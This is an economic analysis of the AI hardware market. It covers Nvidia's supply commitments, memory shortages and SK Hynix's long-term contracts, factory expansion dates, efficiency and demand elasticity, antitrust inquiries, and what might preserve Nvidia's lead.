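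Anthropic's software is a greater threat to Nvidia. Anthropic has built a system that divides its work among Nvidia's and AMD's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A customer that can run its models on four makers' chips can credibly refuse a price increase from any one of them.

### New factories arrive mainly in 2027 and 2028

A memory factory takes two or three years to build and equip, so most companies that will add supply before 2029 have already started. These are some of the larger expansions. Micron and Samsung announced the dates given here in late 2025 and may have changed them since.

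| Expansion | Planned date |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix's M15X memory factory, South Korea | already producing, output rising |
| Micron's first new factory in Idaho | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Kinsus, circuit boards beneath Nvidia's chips | from late 2027, full increase by the third quarter of 2028 |
| Samsung's fifth factory at Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 |
| Micron's second new factory in Idaho | end of 2028 |
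| Micron's New York site | 2030 |

Kinsus plans to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, according to Nvidia (2026). The packaging companies Amkor and SPIL are also expanding for Nvidia.

Most sellers expect the shortage to last beyond 2027. Kress said in August that Nvidia's supply would fall short of demand at least until early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to continue through 2030. Its managers know their order book better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices.

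Amazon's forecast is somewhat better evidence, because Amazon pays for the shortage. Rising prices for memory and other parts added $20 billion to its planned spending for 2026, and it still expected to be short of capacity in 2027 (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). That $20 billion, about 9% of Amazon's capital budget, buys no additional computing, and most of it is probably extra profit for memory makers.

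When supply catches up with demand, prices could fall quickly. In the short run customers can't do much with extra memory, because they also need processors, buildings and power to use it. Suppose a 10% price cut leads them to buy only about 3% more. If new factories add 10% more memory than customers want at the current price, the price would have to fall by about 27% for them to buy it all.

SK Hynix has a lot of room to absorb such a fall, because its costs are about 20 for every 100 of sales. If prices halved and costs stayed the same, its profit on the same chips would fall from 80 to 30, but its operating margin would still be 60%. The memory makers' profits could therefore fall sharply while their margins stayed high. Prices would have to drop by 75% to bring SK Hynix's margin down to 20%, an ordinary level for a good year before the boom.

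### What a long memory contract fixes

Nam reports that SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements with 14 large cloud companies. Hsiao (2026) concludes in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand* that the memory business is, for now, moving from its usual booms and busts towards contract sales. How much the agreements protect SK Hynix depends on their terms, which the company doesn't publish.

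A contract can fix the quantity, the price, or both. The table shows what would happen to a memory maker with costs of 20 per chip if the market price fell from 100 to 50 and half its output were under contract.

| Terms for the contracted half | Average price | Profit per chip | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity fixed, price follows the market | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Quantity fixed, minimum price of 70 | 60 | 40 | 67% |
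| Quantity and price both fixed | 75 | 55 | 73% |

A contract that fixes only the quantity keeps the supplier's factory busy when demand falls, but it doesn't protect the supplier from lower prices. Earlier memory agreements mostly worked this way. They typically lasted about a year, with frequent price negotiations, and they didn't prevent the losses of 2023.

Fixed prices are harder to enforce when the market price falls far enough. In the 2000s, makers of solar panels were short of polysilicon, the purified silicon in their cells, and signed fixed-price contracts, some for ten years or more. The market price then fell from over $400 a kilogram in 2008 to less than $20 by the end of 2012, and many buyers renegotiated. Hemlock, an American supplier, sued a subsidiary of the German panel maker SolarWorld and won a judgment of almost $800 million in 2016. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the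 next year.

SK Hynix's customers are much richer than SolarWorld was and could honour even very unfavourable contracts. But they could also ask for better terms in return for future orders, and a memory maker with idle factories would be tempted to agree. The contracts will probably delay a fall in SK Hynix's profits by a year or two rather than prevent it, because they cover just over half of its capacity and only through 2028, when several of the new factories are due to open.

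### Nvidia's $390 billion of orders

Nvidia has made itself much more dependent on future demand. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026), to $390 billion a year later, according to Shilov. They rose by 40% in the last three months of that period.

The commitments have also grown much faster than Nvidia's business. In October 2025 they equalled about 10 months of its direct costs, and a year later about 40 months.

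Nvidia will need the parts if it meets its forecasts. It expects revenue to grow by 75% in the financial year that begins in February 2027, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). That implies sales of about $740 billion and, at a gross margin of 72.5%, direct costs of about $204 billion. If three-quarters of the $390 billion is split evenly between that year and the next, Nvidia would have to take about $146 billion of parts each year, enough for sales of about $530 billion. Its sales could then fall 28% short of the forecast before it had more parts than it needed.

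But if sales stayed at this year's level of about $424 billion, Nvidia would need only $117 billion of parts a year and would have about $30 billion of parts left over. It could delay some deliveries or use the parts later, but yearly product launches make that harder because memory for one generation may not suit the next. If one kind of product sold less than expected, Nvidia could have a surplus much sooner than these totals imply.

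A US export rule affecting one Nvidia chip in one country cut the company's gross margin by about ten percentage points in a single quarter, even though demand elsewhere was strong. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and parts it could no longer use, and its gross margin for the quarter fell to 60.5%.

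Lower memory prices could also hurt Nvidia. If its contracts fix the price, it will keep paying shortage prices while a rival with fewer commitments buys memory cheaply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reports that Huang had apparently begun to doubt that the buying could continue.

### When does efficiency reduce demand?

Better software and smaller models can reduce the computing needed for each task. But demand for hardware won't fall if customers give AI enough extra work to offset that reduction.

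Suppose a developer halves both the computing used for each request and the price charged for it. Total computing then rises by half if customers make three times as many requests, but falls by a quarter if they make only 1.5 times as many. The price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If computing is the only cost and developers pass on all savings, greater efficiency raises total demand for computing when the elasticity is above 1.

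The condition is stricter if developers have other costs. When computing makes up a share *s* of the price, using 1% less of it lowers the price by only *s*%, so the elasticity has to exceed 1/*s*. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, so the elasticity would have to be above about 2.1, assuming Anthropic passed on the saving in full and kept its other charges the same.

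Amazon's figures give a very rough idea of how much demand actually responds to price. On Bedrock, its service for using various developers' models, customers used about 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter as a year earlier, and spending by the 500 largest American companies rose about sevenfold. If all customers' spending grew as fast, the average price per token fell by almost 60%. The growth in tokens would then imply a price elasticity of about 3.

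That is almost certainly too high, because customers would have used many more tokens even at the old price. Models improved a lot during the year, and agents that work for hours use far more tokens than chatbots. But the figures make it hard to argue that greater efficiency has reduced total demand so far.

Investors made that argument in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a capable model that it had trained unusually cheaply. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Its quarterly data-centre revenue has since tripled. Efficiency could still reduce demand if businesses run out of tasks worth giving to AI or can't reorganise fast enough to use more of it.

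### Competition inquiries

Competition authorities in the United States, Europe and China have all looked into Nvidia, but by the end of 2025 none had forced it to change how it prices or sells its accelerators.

In 2024 news organisations reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought rivals' chips. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena. That year the European Commission asked companies in the industry whether Nvidia bundled its products. French officials had searched Nvidia's local offices in 2023. Such inquiries don't show that Nvidia broke the law, and many end without a formal case.

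China went further. In December 2024 its market regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which it had approved with conditions. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated competition law. The timing, during trade talks with the United States, suggests politics played a part. A fine could be large, but it would hardly affect Nvidia's margin elsewhere, and Nvidia now sells very little in China.

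An order that changed Nvidia's conduct would matter more. While Nvidia rations its chips, customers may worry that buying from AMD will move them further back in Nvidia's queue. A regulator could require Nvidia to publish its rules for allocating chips, or to sell accelerators without its networking equipment. Either step would help rivals compete, and buyers would probably get much of the benefit once parts were no longer scarce.

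But competition cases last longer than chip generations. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for its dealings with PC makers, and the courts were still ruling on the case in 2024. Even an inquiry half as long would end after Nvidia had replaced its products several times. And a ruling against Nvidia would not lower the memory makers' profits.

### What could keep Nvidia ahead?

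Nvidia releases new products about once a year, so a rival that matches its current systems may soon be a generation behind. Suppose Nvidia's newest equipment lets a one-gigawatt site earn $20 billion a year after running costs, and Nvidia charges $40 billion for it. A rival's equipment, a year behind, earns two-thirds as much. Over four years the buyer would earn about $27 billion less with the rival's equipment, so the rival could charge at most about $13 billion. If its direct costs were about $11 billion, similar to Nvidia's, it would have little left for research.

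If the rival were only 10% behind, it could charge up to $32 billion and earn a gross margin of about 66%. A smaller technical lead therefore supports a much smaller price difference, so Nvidia has to keep improving quickly to preserve its margin. Its latest generation, Vera Rubin, is on time and brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, or 17% of Nvidia's revenue. Google is also releasing new chips quickly, including separate ones for training and inference.

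Nvidia's software protects it best among customers too small to justify switching to other chips. Anthropic says that its system for using several kinds of chip took years of significant investment. Few companies can afford that, and Google's 100 or so significant TPU customers are a tiny fraction of the businesses that use Nvidia's chips. Coding agents could weaken this protection by making it much cheaper to rewrite and test programs for other hardware, which would help smaller customers most.

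Nvidia has also reserved many of the parts that a rival would need, including output from Kinsus production lines that don't exist yet. Google and Amazon are rich enough to make similar agreements, but a smaller chip designer may be unable to get parts at a reasonable price.

This protection works only while parts are scarce. When the new factories open, rivals will be able to buy memory and packaging without reserving them years ahead, and Nvidia will still have to pay for what it has ordered.
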